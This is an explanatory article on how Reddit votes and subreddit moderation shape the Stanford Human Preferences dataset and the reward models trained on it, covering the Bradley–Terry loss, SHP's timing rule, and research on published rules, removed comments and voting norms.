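# How Subreddit Rules and Moderator Removals Shape Preference Data Made from Reddit Votes

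## How Reddit votes become preference data

Preference data record which of two answers people like better. Developers use these records to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give the kind of answer people choose. Companies usually pay annotators to make the comparisons, but some researchers take them from Reddit, a discussion site where unpaid users vote each other's comments up and down. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public collection of several hundred thousand pairs of answers, with votes from 18 Reddit communities used to label one answer in each pair as better. Each community has its own standards for answers, and volunteer moderators remove many answers that don't meet them, some before many people have voted.

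### Posts, comments and votes

Reddit, which reported 121.4 million daily users in the last quarter of 2025, is divided into communities called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own subject and a name in the form r/name, such as r/AskCulinary for cooking questions or r/LegalAdvice for legal questions. A user starts a discussion with a post, and other users comment on the post or reply to each other's comments. A direct reply to the post is called a top-level comment. In subreddits where users post questions, most top-level comments are answers, and SHP treats them as answers.

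Any registered user can give a comment one upvote or one downvote. Reddit shows the comment's score beside it, which SHP defines as upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so a comment with no votes has a score of 1. According to *What Is Reddit?*, the highest-scoring comments appear first by default, though readers can choose another order. The voting arrows come with no instruction to judge a particular quality, so an upvote can mean that an answer is correct, funny, or kind, or that the voter had the same problem.

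Volunteers moderate each subreddit, while the company enforces rules for the whole site, according to the outline of Reddit's annual report in Medici List's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). A comment's disappearance is called a removal if a moderator or moderation program took it down, and a deletion if the commenter did.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label for the preferred one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with such data, points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Lambert also writes that a team buying comparisons from a specialist firm can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. This expense makes votes that people have already cast look attractive.

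Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer to a question a single number, its reward. They usually start with an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the question and answer into that number. They then train the combined model to give preferred answers higher rewards than rejected ones.

The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a positive strength *p*, and that people choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). If the strength is the exponential of the reward *r*, this becomes

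$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *x* is the question and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each pair, training tries to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{preferred}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the preferred answer has reward 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the label were reversed, the loss would be about 1.31. Only the difference matters because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

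The reward model replaces human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods can carry habits that earned votes on Reddit into a chatbot's replies.

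### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built SHP at Stanford to train reward models and evaluate machine-written text. It contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to philosophy. Each pair consists of two top-level comments on the same post, so both come from the same subreddit.

People wrote all of the answers in SHP, whereas in HH-RLHF, a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, individual annotators compared replies that a language model had produced. SHP's label is the net result of however many people voted. SHP's makers want the label to reflect which answer is more helpful, and they advise against using it to teach a model to avoid harm. They also warn that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one.

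The label records which comment scored higher, but not by how much. A pair with scores of 400 and 5 is labeled the same way as a pair with scores of 6 and 5. The dataset also lists the ratio of the two scores, and Stanford's team recommends trying it as a filter. On r/AskCulinary, they trained a model only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, using no more than five pairs per post. It predicted the closer votes better than a model trained on all the pairs. Some of the gain may come from the cap on pairs per post, since they changed both things at once.

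In *WorldPM*, a study of reward models trained on forum votes, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the score difference mattered much less. They sorted pairs from the question-and-answer network StackExchange into four groups by score difference, trained a model on each group, and got similar results from all four on outside benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because predicting votes on a cooking forum is a different test from agreeing with judgments made elsewhere.

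### Why the order of posting matters

The obvious way to make pairs from votes is to prefer the comment with the higher score, but this favors early comments, which have longer to collect votes and at first face little competition for the top of the page. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth. That figure is for posts, but a reader of a long comment thread also starts at the top.

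Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, measured the advantage of commenting early. They collected about 3.16 million direct replies to 96,123 posts in 11 mental-health subreddits. They then simulated voting in which votes arrived evenly over time and each went to a random comment already present. Early comments did well in the simulation simply because they were exposed for longer. They did even better in the real data, which Ye and colleagues attribute to readers' attention to comments that already rank high. When two comments tie, Reddit lists the older one first, which also helps early comments.

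The earliest comments were not the best, either. The team had ChatGPT-4 rate every comment on seven qualities, including relevance and empathy, and comments from the first half hour scored lower than those from the second half hour. A language model's ratings are a rough guide to what a distressed person finds useful, but the skew in the votes does not depend on them.

SHP deals with this by a timing rule. It counts one comment as preferred to another only if the preferred comment has the higher score and was not posted before the other. One line of Stanford's description reverses the timing condition, but the description's introduction and a data field confirm the rule as given here. The field records how many seconds after the other comment the preferred one was posted, and it is never less than zero.

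An invented thread shows the effect. Someone asks r/AskBaking why their bread stays pale, and four answers come in:

| Answer | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The oven runs too cool | 9:00 | 40 |
| There is too much steam | 9:20 | 65 |
| Brush the loaf with milk | 11:00 | 12 |
| The long rise used up the sugar | 14:00 | 30 |

Four answers make six possible pairs, and the rule keeps two. It ranks the steam answer above the oven answer because the steam answer was posted twenty minutes later and still scored higher. It ranks the sugar answer above the milk answer because the sugar answer was also posted later and scored higher. The rule discards the pair with the widest gap, 65 against 12, because the steam answer was posted an hour and forty minutes before the milk answer, and nobody can tell how much of the gap that head start explains.

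This inference is sensible, but it assumes that later comments are at a disadvantage. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news. A busy thread can draw several waves of readers, and a comment posted during a later wave may gain votes from it. None of these four subreddits is in SHP, so the finding does not directly undermine the dataset, but it is a reason to check how well the timing rule holds in each subreddit.

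*Talking to the crowd* (2015) took an older approach that avoids the premise. It compared ten comments posted one after another within a short window, so that all had roughly the same exposure. That method can keep pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, which SHP cannot, but SHP can use comments posted many hours apart.

The timing rule also doesn't correct for voters' influence on one another. Scores are public, and Stanford's team cautions that a high score attracts further upvotes, so the total may differ from what independent voters would have produced. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers cast single random votes on Reddit. One extra upvote raised the scores of posts but had no significant effect on comments, whereas one extra downvote lowered the average score of both. Because SHP consists of comments, a stray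 early downvote may distort its scores more than a stray early upvote would.

### SHP-2 and the users of these data

Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, expands the collection to 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 StackExchange sites. It requires fewer votes for StackExchange answers than for Reddit answers, on the grounds that StackExchange is moderated more strictly, and so relies on moderators for part of its quality control.

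Stanford's team trained two public reward models, called SteamSHP, on the original SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), picks the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller, with 780 million, in 72.0%. Guessing would give about 50%. Researchers still test methods on SHP. For example, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) evaluates its method on SHP and HH-RLHF.

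Anthropic collected its own Reddit vote data before SHP existed, using a different method, and did not publish it. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, collected 800,000 pairs of replies from each of Reddit, StackExchange and Quora. They picked two replies at random from those with different vote totals, and they don't mention any requirement about which reply was posted first. All six pairs in the bread thread would have been eligible.

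The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each source. On a benchmark of choices by chatbot users, the Reddit version matched the users' choices 55.1% of the time and the StackExchange version 62.8%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects errors, the Reddit version scored 60.7% and the StackExchange version 72.5%. The team then used StackExchange alone, and suggested that its stricter quality control makes its votes more reliable. They may be right, but the comparison cannot establish this because the forums also differ in their subjects and users, and the missing timing rule may have hurt the Reddit pairs more.

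*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* describes each SHP pair as containing one response that Reddit users annotated as more helpful. This common shorthand obscures how voting differs from annotation. Annotators work from written instructions and see both answers, whereas Reddit's voters had no shared instructions, and many will have read only one answer in a pair. Voters also saw only the answers that moderators had not removed by the time they voted. If a moderator of r/AskBaking had removed the steam answer before Stanford collected the thread, the oven answer would also have dropped out of the data, since it appears in no other pair.

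Voters who compared the remaining answers applied their subreddit's standards. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, notes from earlier research that upvotes follow both how a comment is written and what behaviour its community rewards. Readers of r/AskHistorians expect sources, while readers of r/ExplainLikeImFive want a simple explanation. SHP gives both groups' choices the same kind of label, and a reward model trained on all of them has to fit them with one set of parameters. It remains unclear how far those parameters reflect what people find helpful and how far they reflect what each subreddit allowed and rewarded.

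## Written rules and unwritten norms, and how researchers measure them

A reward model trained on Reddit votes learns from the answers that a subreddit leaves up and the ones it upvotes, so judging the model requires knowing the subreddit's standards. These include rules, which the subreddit has published, and norms, which members share whether or not anyone has written them down. Researchers have looked for both in published rules, removed comments, and votes. These sources give different results because moderators also remove comments that break no published rule, and voters reward styles that no rule covers.

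### Published rules

Moderators usually post their rules in a sidebar next to the discussion. For *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) drew 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 ranked by activity and read any rules they had. Just over half (523) had rules, with an average of about seven each. The team sorted these 3,789 rules into 24 overlapping types, such as harassment, spam and formatting. Of the subreddits with rules, 97% had rules about what users could post or how to behave, and 45% had formatting rules. Only 13% had a rule against low-quality content, the type closest to a standard for a good answer.

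Only 3% of these rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. A subreddit's subject predicted its rules better than its number of subscribers did. For example, 56% of art subreddits had a copyright rule, and 67% of politics subreddits had a hate speech rule, though the sample included only 17 politics subreddits.

The team then trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to detect each type of rule from a subreddit's description, and ran them on 100,000 subreddits. About a quarter had rules. The lower share is expected because the larger sample reached further down the ranking, where subreddits are less likely to have rules. The figures for particular types of rules are less reliable. Among subreddits with rules, 56% mentioned enforcement or consequences in the sample the team read by hand, compared with 90% in the sample labeled by the classifiers. Such rules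 were more common in active subreddits, so the share should have been lower in the larger, less active sample.

Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) tracked subreddit rules over time in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*. From subreddit pages archived by the Wayback Machine, they recovered 67,545 different rules that 5,225 communities had posted between April 2018 and December 2023. These communities produced about two thirds of all activity on Reddit. The language model GPT-4o labeled the rules with 17 attributes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.71 against human labels, while two people labeling independently scored 0.83 against each other.

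For each kind of rule, the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen community had at least one such rule at a random moment in those years.

| Kind of rule | Share of communities |
|---|---|
| Content of posts and comments | 89.7% |
| Spam, reposts, off-topic or low-quality material | 74.5% |
| Respect for others | 72.2% |
| Format of posts | 43.6% |
| Advertising and selling | 42.7% |
| Links and outside content | 35.6% |
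| Who may take part | 20.9% |
| Votes, scores or karma (a user's running total) | 3.6% |

The figure in the second row is far higher than the 13% that Fiesler and colleagues found for low-quality content, partly because that row also covers spam, reposts and off-topic material. Some of these rules apply only to the person asking the question. For example, a rule that titles must begin with "ELI5" affects which questions appear but has no direct effect on which answer scores higher.

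A community's list of rules lasted 378 days on average before it changed, so a dataset with several years of answers from one subreddit probably mixes answers written under different rules. Larger communities had more rules, about nine on average in the largest and four in the smallest. Leibmann and colleagues give no yearly figures for each kind of rule, so we can't tell from their work whether Reddit's standards for answers became stricter.

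The researchers did examine how rules relate to members' opinions of their moderators. They used a language model to sort 3.8 million posts and comments about moderation into positive, neutral and negative. On average, 11% were positive and 32% negative. Comparing communities with and without a certain rule would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, 53.4% of news communities had rules about links, against 33.8% of other communities, so if news communities were typically more hostile to moderators, link rules would seem to cause that hostility.

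The team corrected for this by weighting each community by 1 divided by the estimated probability of its choice, given its topic and size. Communities that made unusual choices therefore counted more. If topic were the only factor, a news community with a link rule would get a weight of 1/0.534 ≈ 1.9, and any other community with one would get 1/0.338 ≈ 3.0. After weighting, the groups with and without the rule have a similar mix of topics.

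After this correction, the share of comments about moderators that were positive was 1.83 percentage points higher in communities with rules about who may take part. Rules that tell people what to do were associated with more positive comments, and prohibitions with more negative ones. The team also studied 6,645 cases in which a community added a rule. Soon afterwards, the positive share rose by 0.61 points and the negative share fell by 0.77, but opinion returned to its earlier level after about six months. The team had too few cases to compare the effects of different kinds of rule.

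These effects are small, and attentive moderators may explain both the new rules and the goodwill. Members' approval of their moderators also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The more serious limit for preference data is that researchers can't tell from a posted rule whether anyone enforces it.

### Removed comments

Removals are a more direct record of enforcement, but Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with "[removed]". Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, got around this by recording comments as users posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017, and requesting each one from Reddit again 24 hours later. If the text had changed to "[removed]", they counted the comment as a removal and looked up the original text in their own records. "[deleted]" meant that the commenter had deleted it.

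Moderators had told the researchers that most removals happen within a day. Any comment that moderators removed later went into the data as accepted.

This produced 4.6 million removed comments. The researchers discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove everything beneath a removed comment, whatever it says. They also excluded non-English subreddits, subreddits with fewer than 5,000 removals, and notices posted by AutoModerator, a Reddit program that removes or holds back content matching conditions set by moderators. That left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits. Five of these subreddits are also in SHP: r/AskHistorians, r/AskScience, r/ChangeMyView, r/ExplainLikeImFive and r/LegalAdvice.

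For each subreddit, the team trained a separate classifier to predict removal, using the subreddit's removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments, including those from the other 99 subreddits. The results estimate whether, for example, r/AskHistorians moderators would have removed a comment from r/gaming if someone had posted it in their subreddit.

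The team grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar decisions about the same comments, which separates moderators' standards from subject matter. Grouping the removed comments by their wording would have placed a basketball forum beside other sports forums because of its topic, whatever its moderators tolerate. The most stable result had ten clusters. Six contained between 3 and 43 subreddits, and r/AskScience, r/AskReddit, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs each formed a cluster alone.

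To find out what set a cluster apart, the researchers took the share of classifiers inside it that would remove a comment and divided it by the share outside. If 20 of a cluster's 22 classifiers would remove a joke, but only 13 of the other 78 would, the ratio is 0.91/0.17, or about 5.5. The team kept the 1% of comments with the highest ratios and used a program to sort them into ten topics by vocabulary. Three people then read ten comments from each topic and named the norm the comments seemed to break. Across all the clusters, the readers could name a norm for 68 of 100 topics.

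Chandrasekharan and colleagues call a norm *macro* if it holds across most of Reddit, *meso* if a group of subreddits shares it, and *micro* if it belongs to a single subreddit. They looked for macro norms in comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove, and found eight. Most concern abuse, such as slurs, hate speech, personal attacks and insults to moderators. Many of the 21 meso norms and 15 micro norms concern comments that are perfectly polite. Several of these bear on what an answer may contain:

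| What moderators appear to remove | Where |
|---|---|
| Personal anecdotes | r/AskScience; a cluster of mostly gaming subreddits; a cluster with r/churning and r/nosleep |
| Comments that only say thanks | r/AskScience; r/AskReddit; the cluster with r/ExplainLikeImFive; a cluster with r/videos and r/gifs |
| School-level science | r/AskScience |
| Jokes and sarcasm | The cluster with r/AskHistorians, r/ChangeMyView and r/LegalAdvice |
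| Wikipedia links used as support | r/AskReddit; the largest cluster, with r/relationships and r/politics; the cluster with r/churning and r/nosleep |

The norm against anecdotes probably affects preference data the most. People often answer questions with anecdotes such as "The same thing happened to my aunt," and many readers find them helpful. The published rules of r/AskScience forbid such answers, and its moderators remove them. Comments that only say thanks matter less, because people usually post them as replies to other comments, and SHP uses only top-level comments.

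Chandrasekharan and colleagues describe a norm against using high-school science to explain new discoveries, but the evidence for it is thin. Their example is a commenter's story about once believing that a car battery left out overnight would turn into acidic goo, and putting one outside the principal's house as a prank. The rule against anecdotes would explain that removal just as well.

Other norms on the list may be by-products of the method. In the largest cluster, which includes r/aww and r/nba, the readers named "excessive hedging" and "talking about guns". Moderators of r/aww, a subreddit for cute animals, seem unlikely to object to hedging. These comments may come from arguments that moderators shut down for other reasons, and the readers saw them without the surrounding discussion. The classifiers also made many mistakes, with an average F1 score of 71.4%. F1 penalizes both false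 alarms and missed removals, and a perfect classifier would score 100%.

The method misses norms that nobody breaks, because they lead to no removals, and it misses violations that moderators never see. The data also cover only 2016 and 2017. Still, Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the norms they identified were not in the published rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for instance, removed comments that cited Wikipedia, though no written rule forbade it.

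### Votes

Votes can record milder preferences than removals do, since a reader may downvote a comment that no moderator would remove. But a score also depends on the topic, the time of posting and the other comments in the thread. To measure how voters respond to a single trait of a comment, researchers have to hold the rest constant.

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured norms by rewriting comments. It started from the return potential model, a 1960s theory that treats a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis is the amount of some behavior, such as formality, and the height is the group's approval. The peak marks the level of formality the group approves of most.

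The team estimated such curves for 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, using three models:

- The first model rated a trait. The researchers trained it to pick the more formal of two comments, and a comment's formality was the share of comparisons it won.
- The second predicted a comment's score from its text, the post's title and the time of posting. The team trained a separate version for each subreddit, and on average these picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time.
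- The third, the language model Llama 3, rewrote real comments at five levels of a trait, for example from very casual to very formal, while trying to preserve the content.

For a comment *a* and its rewrite *a′*, the researchers compared the change in the trait, φ, with the change in the score predicted for subreddit *c*, ψ<sub>c</sub>:

$$\Delta\phi = \phi(a') - \phi(a), \qquad \Delta\psi_c = \psi_c(a') - \psi_c(a)$$

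In the researchers' example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. They attribute the three extra points to the increase in formality, and they average over many comments to produce the curve.

In the three politics subreddits, predicted approval barely changed from formal to neutral comments, then dropped steeply as comments became more casual. In r/AskScience, predicted approval rose as comments became more supportive, and it rose less in its parody, r/ShittyAskScience. People who posted in r/wallstreetbets, which is known for profanity and risky trades, were more polite and formal when they commented in r/stocks, so differences between subreddits aren't only due to who posts in them.

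The curves show predicted votes on artificial comments, so they depend on how good the predictions and the rewrites are. Reviewers who knew the subreddits judged 81% of the original comments to be human-written, but only half of the rewrites. A rewrite that sounds machine-written differs from the original in more than formality, and those other differences may also affect the predicted score.

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) takes a broader approach, using a language model to name the values expressed in highly upvoted comments. Some values earned upvotes across most of Reddit, and others only in a few communities. According to *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026), the study covered 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits and found 64 values in data from 2016 and 72 in data from 2022. Standard measures of prosocial language, such as politeness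 and supportiveness, did not capture about 82% of these values. A developer who assumed that upvotes mainly reward kindness would therefore miss most of what voters responded to. However, the list depends on how well the model identifies values, and *VASTU* (2026) reports that language models struggle to recognize what online communities value.

A value can be common in popular comments without having caused their popularity. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues tried to estimate causes, using 11 million posts from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as successful if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They compared successful posts with posts from the bottom half, made in the same subreddit on the same day. They also adjusted for the author's earlier scores, posting rate, removals and account age, and for the hour of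 posting.

The results are changes in odds, the chance that a post succeeds divided by the chance that it doesn't. Framing a post as a broad invitation to discuss something instead of a narrow request for help had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in this framing, a typical amount of variation between posts, raised the odds by 43%, which would take a post from a 25% chance of success to about 32%. A similar increase in readability raised the odds by 40%, while a higher proportion of questions lowered them by 29%.

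Most other effects were much smaller. Toxic language lowered the odds by 5% and tentative words such as "maybe" lowered them by 3%. Comparisons raised the odds by 3% and causal words such as "because" raised them by 2%. New users had 6% lower odds than established ones but gained more from readable writing.

These estimates are causal only if no unmeasured factor influenced both the wording and the score, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot test. For example, a funny idea may lead to simpler sentences and also win votes on its own. The study covers posts, not the comments that make up preference pairs, so the penalty for questions is weak evidence about answers, though readers may well value readable answers too. If the penalty for tentative wording extends to answers, a reward model trained on votes could learn to favor confident answers even when doubt is justified.

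The style of successful posts also differed between subreddits. Goyal and colleagues trained models to predict a post's success from its language and measured how often each model ranked a successful post above an unsuccessful one. A single model for all 100 subreddits ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, while separate models for each subreddit averaged about 73%. The separate models helped most where a subreddit's language was unusual, as in r/nosleep, a forum for horror stories. In some subreddits built around memes or images, the single model did better.

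Goyal and colleagues then checked whether published rules included advice on the style that voters rewarded. They read the rules of five subreddits (r/pcmasterrace, r/worldnews, r/DnD, r/gtaonline and r/unpopularopinion) and looked for ten features that had affected scores. The rules covered civility and clear titles, and some discouraged informal wording, but they contained almost no advice to use comparisons, give numbers or explain causes. The team calls this a "policy-practice gap".

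Part of the gap is expected, since no moderator would write a rule requiring more numbers to raise the odds of a high score by 2%. The researchers also chose these five subreddits because their models predicted success best there, and none of the five is in SHP. But readability had a large effect, and the rules covered it mostly for titles. Someone who read only a subreddit's rules would learn how to avoid a removal but not how to write something that members like.

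### What removals and downvotes leave in the data

Moderators and voters can both enforce the same norm, but they affect preference data very differently. Suppose someone asks r/AskScience why ice floats. One commenter describes skating on a lake as a child, and an hour later another explains how water molecules are arranged in ice. If moderators leave the anecdote up and readers downvote it, the explanation will have the higher score, and SHP will gain a pair in which the anecdote is the rejected answer.

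A reward model can learn from this pair. Suppose it currently gives the anecdote a reward of 1.0 and the explanation 0.5. Under the loss used to train reward models, the strength of the push that lowers the rejected answer's reward is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{preferred}}\big) = \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$$

Training on the pair changes the rewards less as the explanation's reward rises above the anecdote's. If a moderator removes the anecdote before anyone collects the thread, the pair doesn't exist and can't affect the rewards. The model's reward for anecdotes on science questions then depends on pairs from elsewhere, including subreddits where voters favor anecdotes.

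Strict enforcement can make a norm invisible in votes. If moderators remove every anecdote, none of the surviving answers contains one, so comparing their scores can't show that the community objects to anecdotes. Score predictors like those of Park and colleagues have the same limitation, because they learn from comments that stayed up long enough to collect votes. A norm that moderators enforce only some of the time leaves more evidence, because readers can vote on the violations that stay up.

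Downvoted answers don't always appear in the preference data either. If the skating story had been posted after the explanation, SHP's timing rule would have excluded the pair.

A score combines many readers' votes, so it can show mild disapproval, while a removal is a yes-or-no decision that a single moderator or a program can make. The public thread shows that a comment was removed but not its text. To learn from removals, a developer would need copies of comments saved before moderators removed them, like those that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected.

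## What different question forums demand of an answer

Moderators of r/AskScience would remove the skating anecdote, but moderators of other question forums might keep it, because the forums differ in what an answer is supposed to do. The eight forums in this table supply about half of SHP's pairs.

| Forum | Pairs in SHP | What it asks of a direct reply |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskCulinary | 50,367 | Practical help with a cooking question |
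| r/ChangeMyView | 41,646 | A challenge to some part of the poster's opinion |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 32,945 | An explanation that holds inside the fictional world |
| r/LegalAdvice | 23,287 | Lawful, on-topic advice about a legal problem |
| r/ExplainLikeImFive | 21,676 | A simple explanation in the commenter's own words |
| r/AskScience | 15,192 | A scientific explanation without personal anecdotes |
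| r/AskDocs | 7,219 | Medical information from verified professionals or anyone else |
| r/AskHistorians | 3,541 | A full, well-informed answer without speculation or anecdotes |

### The forums' rules

r/AskHistorians, which Gilbert (2020) examined as a case of public scholarship in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, has the most demanding list of rules. *MoMoE* (2025), a study of AI tools for moderators, summarizes the subreddit's nine rules for comments. Three of them require courtesy and forbid bigotry and political agendas. The other six concern the quality of the answer. It must be in-depth, show familiarity with the topic, and cite the source of any quotation. It can't be speculative or anecdotal, and it can't consist only of links and quotations, or only of jokes.

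Most comments in SHP cite nothing, but Stanford's team names r/AskHistorians as an exception because the forum expects citations. Some of those citations are incomplete in the reward model's training data, because when a commenter turned a word into a link, the team kept the word and dropped the web address. If a historian wrote "the ship's log is here" and linked "here" to an archive, the training text includes the sentence but not the link.

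None of the five comment rules for r/ChangeMyView requires sources or forbids personal experience. A top-level comment must challenge the poster, and according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), questioning one aspect of the poster's view is enough. No comment may be rude, accuse someone of bad faith, or fail to contribute meaningfully. The remaining rule forbids misuse of deltas, the marks that users award to comments that changed their view.

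ChangeMyView also has rules for posters. According to *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), they must hold the view themselves, be open to changing it, explain it in at least 500 characters, and be ready to start discussing it within three hours.

On r/LegalAdvice, people who ask a question must give their city and state, since the law depends on where they live. Vice reported that moderators there remove many comments for being off-topic or abusive, or for advising something illegal.

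*The Branch Not Taken* (2024) describes r/ExplainLikeImFive as a place for explaining complex subjects in the simplest terms, and notes that discussions on r/AskScience often refer to good scientific sources. The moderators of r/ExplainLikeImFive have long required direct replies to be real explanations, so a joke, an anecdote or even a correct one-line answer doesn't qualify. Commenters on r/AskScienceFiction are supposed to answer from inside the story, so "The writers needed a twist" isn't a suitable answer there, even if it is the true reason for a character's decision.

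### Expert flair

Some forums mark experts with flair, a label beside the username. On r/AskHistorians, flair names the user's area of expertise, and users earn it through their answers, regardless of academic qualifications. According to a report by the American Historical Association (2016), applicants submit three answers they have posted on the forum. Moderators, who have gone through the same process, judge whether the answers are in-depth, rest on legitimate sources, and give enough context. They also send applicants feedback. Answers by flaired users are often as long as an undergraduate essay.

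According to the report, most of the forum's users were men aged 18 to 35 in the United States, and few flaired users specialized in women's history or the history of non-Western regions. Strict rules can't produce a good answer on a subject if no one on the forum knows it well.

r/AskScience calls its flaired users panelists and gives more weight to formal training. Its calls for panelists have asked for study at the graduate level in a science, as well as examples of the applicant's answers. Moderators of r/AskDocs verify health professionals, but *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* notes that members of the public can answer too.

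The moderators of r/LegalAdvice told Vice that about 60% of them were attorneys. But in Stanford Law School's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers For Legal Help*, the law professor Deborah Rhode argues that experience in a field predicts good legal service better than legal credentials do. She means experience handling such cases, not having been sued.

Voters can see flair, and some probably upvote an answer because the flair identifies its author as a verified doctor. SHP records each comment's text, score and time of posting, but not its author's flair. If two answers make the same claim and the doctor's gets more votes, a reward model trained on SHP can only use the wording to predict the difference. It may learn to reward a confident clinical tone, which anyone can imitate.

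### Strictness, purpose and conflict

Some of these differences are only in strictness. A cook who explains a technique and cites a food scientist would be welcome on r/AskCulinary, though few people there would insist on the citation. In a sample record from that forum, included in Stanford's description of SHP, someone asks how to separate ten pounds of raspberries down to the seeds. A commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme used on citrus, but isn't sure it would work on raspberries. Moderators of r/AskHistorians would have grounds to remove a guess like this. But an answer from someone who had tested the enzyme would be better by either forum's standards, so a difference in strictness alone doesn't change which of two answers is better.

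What counts as a good answer depends on the forum's purpose. Suppose someone posts a correct opinion on r/ChangeMyView. The most accurate reply might be "You're right," followed by the evidence, but the forum's rules require top-level comments to challenge the poster. If moderators enforce the rule well, both answers dispute what the poster wrote in nearly all of the forum's 41,646 pairs in SHP. The votes can show which objection readers liked better, but not whether they would have preferred agreement.

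How simple an answer should be also depends on the forum's purpose. A physicist's derivation may be an excellent reply on r/AskScience but a poor one on r/ExplainLikeImFive, even though answers on both should get the physics right.

In other cases, one forum allows what another forbids. A commenter on r/ChangeMyView can use a year spent working in a prison to dispute an opinion about prisons, but a reply based on such a memory would break r/AskHistorians' rule against anecdotes. People visit r/AskDocs for medical advice, which r/science, a forum not in SHP, forbids. r/science also removes personal anecdotes from people who aren't professionals.

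A forum's purpose often leads to rules that conflict with those of other forums. r/ChangeMyView exists to test opinions, so it requires disagreement and rejects answers that most other forums would accept. Such conflicts are the hardest differences for a reward model to handle, because it can't give the same text both a high and a low reward unless something in its input shows which forum's standard applies. Sometimes the wording of the question identifies the forum. Titles on r/ChangeMyView must begin with "CMV:", which Stanford's team expanded to "Change my view that". But a question about why bread rises has no such marker and could come from any of several forums.

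### One question under four sets of rules

An invented example shows how much the forum matters. Someone wants to know why ship's biscuit, the hard bread that sailors ate, kept for months at sea. Three people answer:

- The first writes eight paragraphs on how navies baked, packed and inspected biscuit, explains why dry food resists mold, and cites two histories and a set of naval records.
- The second writes: "Bakers dried it out almost completely, and mold and bacteria need water to grow."
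- The third baked some from an old recipe, left it in a jar for three years, and reports that it still tastes exactly as bad as it did on the first day.

On r/ChangeMyView, the asker has to state an opinion, such as "CMV: Ship's biscuit lasted only because sailors were willing to eat rotten food." All three replies dispute that opinion. The table shows what the written rules imply for each reply.

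| Answer | r/AskHistorians | r/AskScience | r/ExplainLikeImFive | r/ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with sources | Stays | Stays | Stays if a layperson can follow it | Stays |
| Short and correct | Removed for lack of depth | Probably stays | Removed as too short to be an explanation | Probably stays |
| Personal story | Removed | Removed | Removed | Probably stays |

If moderators followed the table, only one answer would survive on r/AskHistorians and one on r/ExplainLikeImFive, so neither could supply a preference pair. r/AskScience could supply at most one pair, and r/ChangeMyView at most three. Only the votes on r/ChangeMyView could show how voters rank the story against the other answers.

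The results on r/ChangeMyView also depend on the poster's opinion. If the poster had written "CMV: Ship's biscuit lasted because bakers dried it out," the same three replies would all support the poster, and moderators could remove every one of them.

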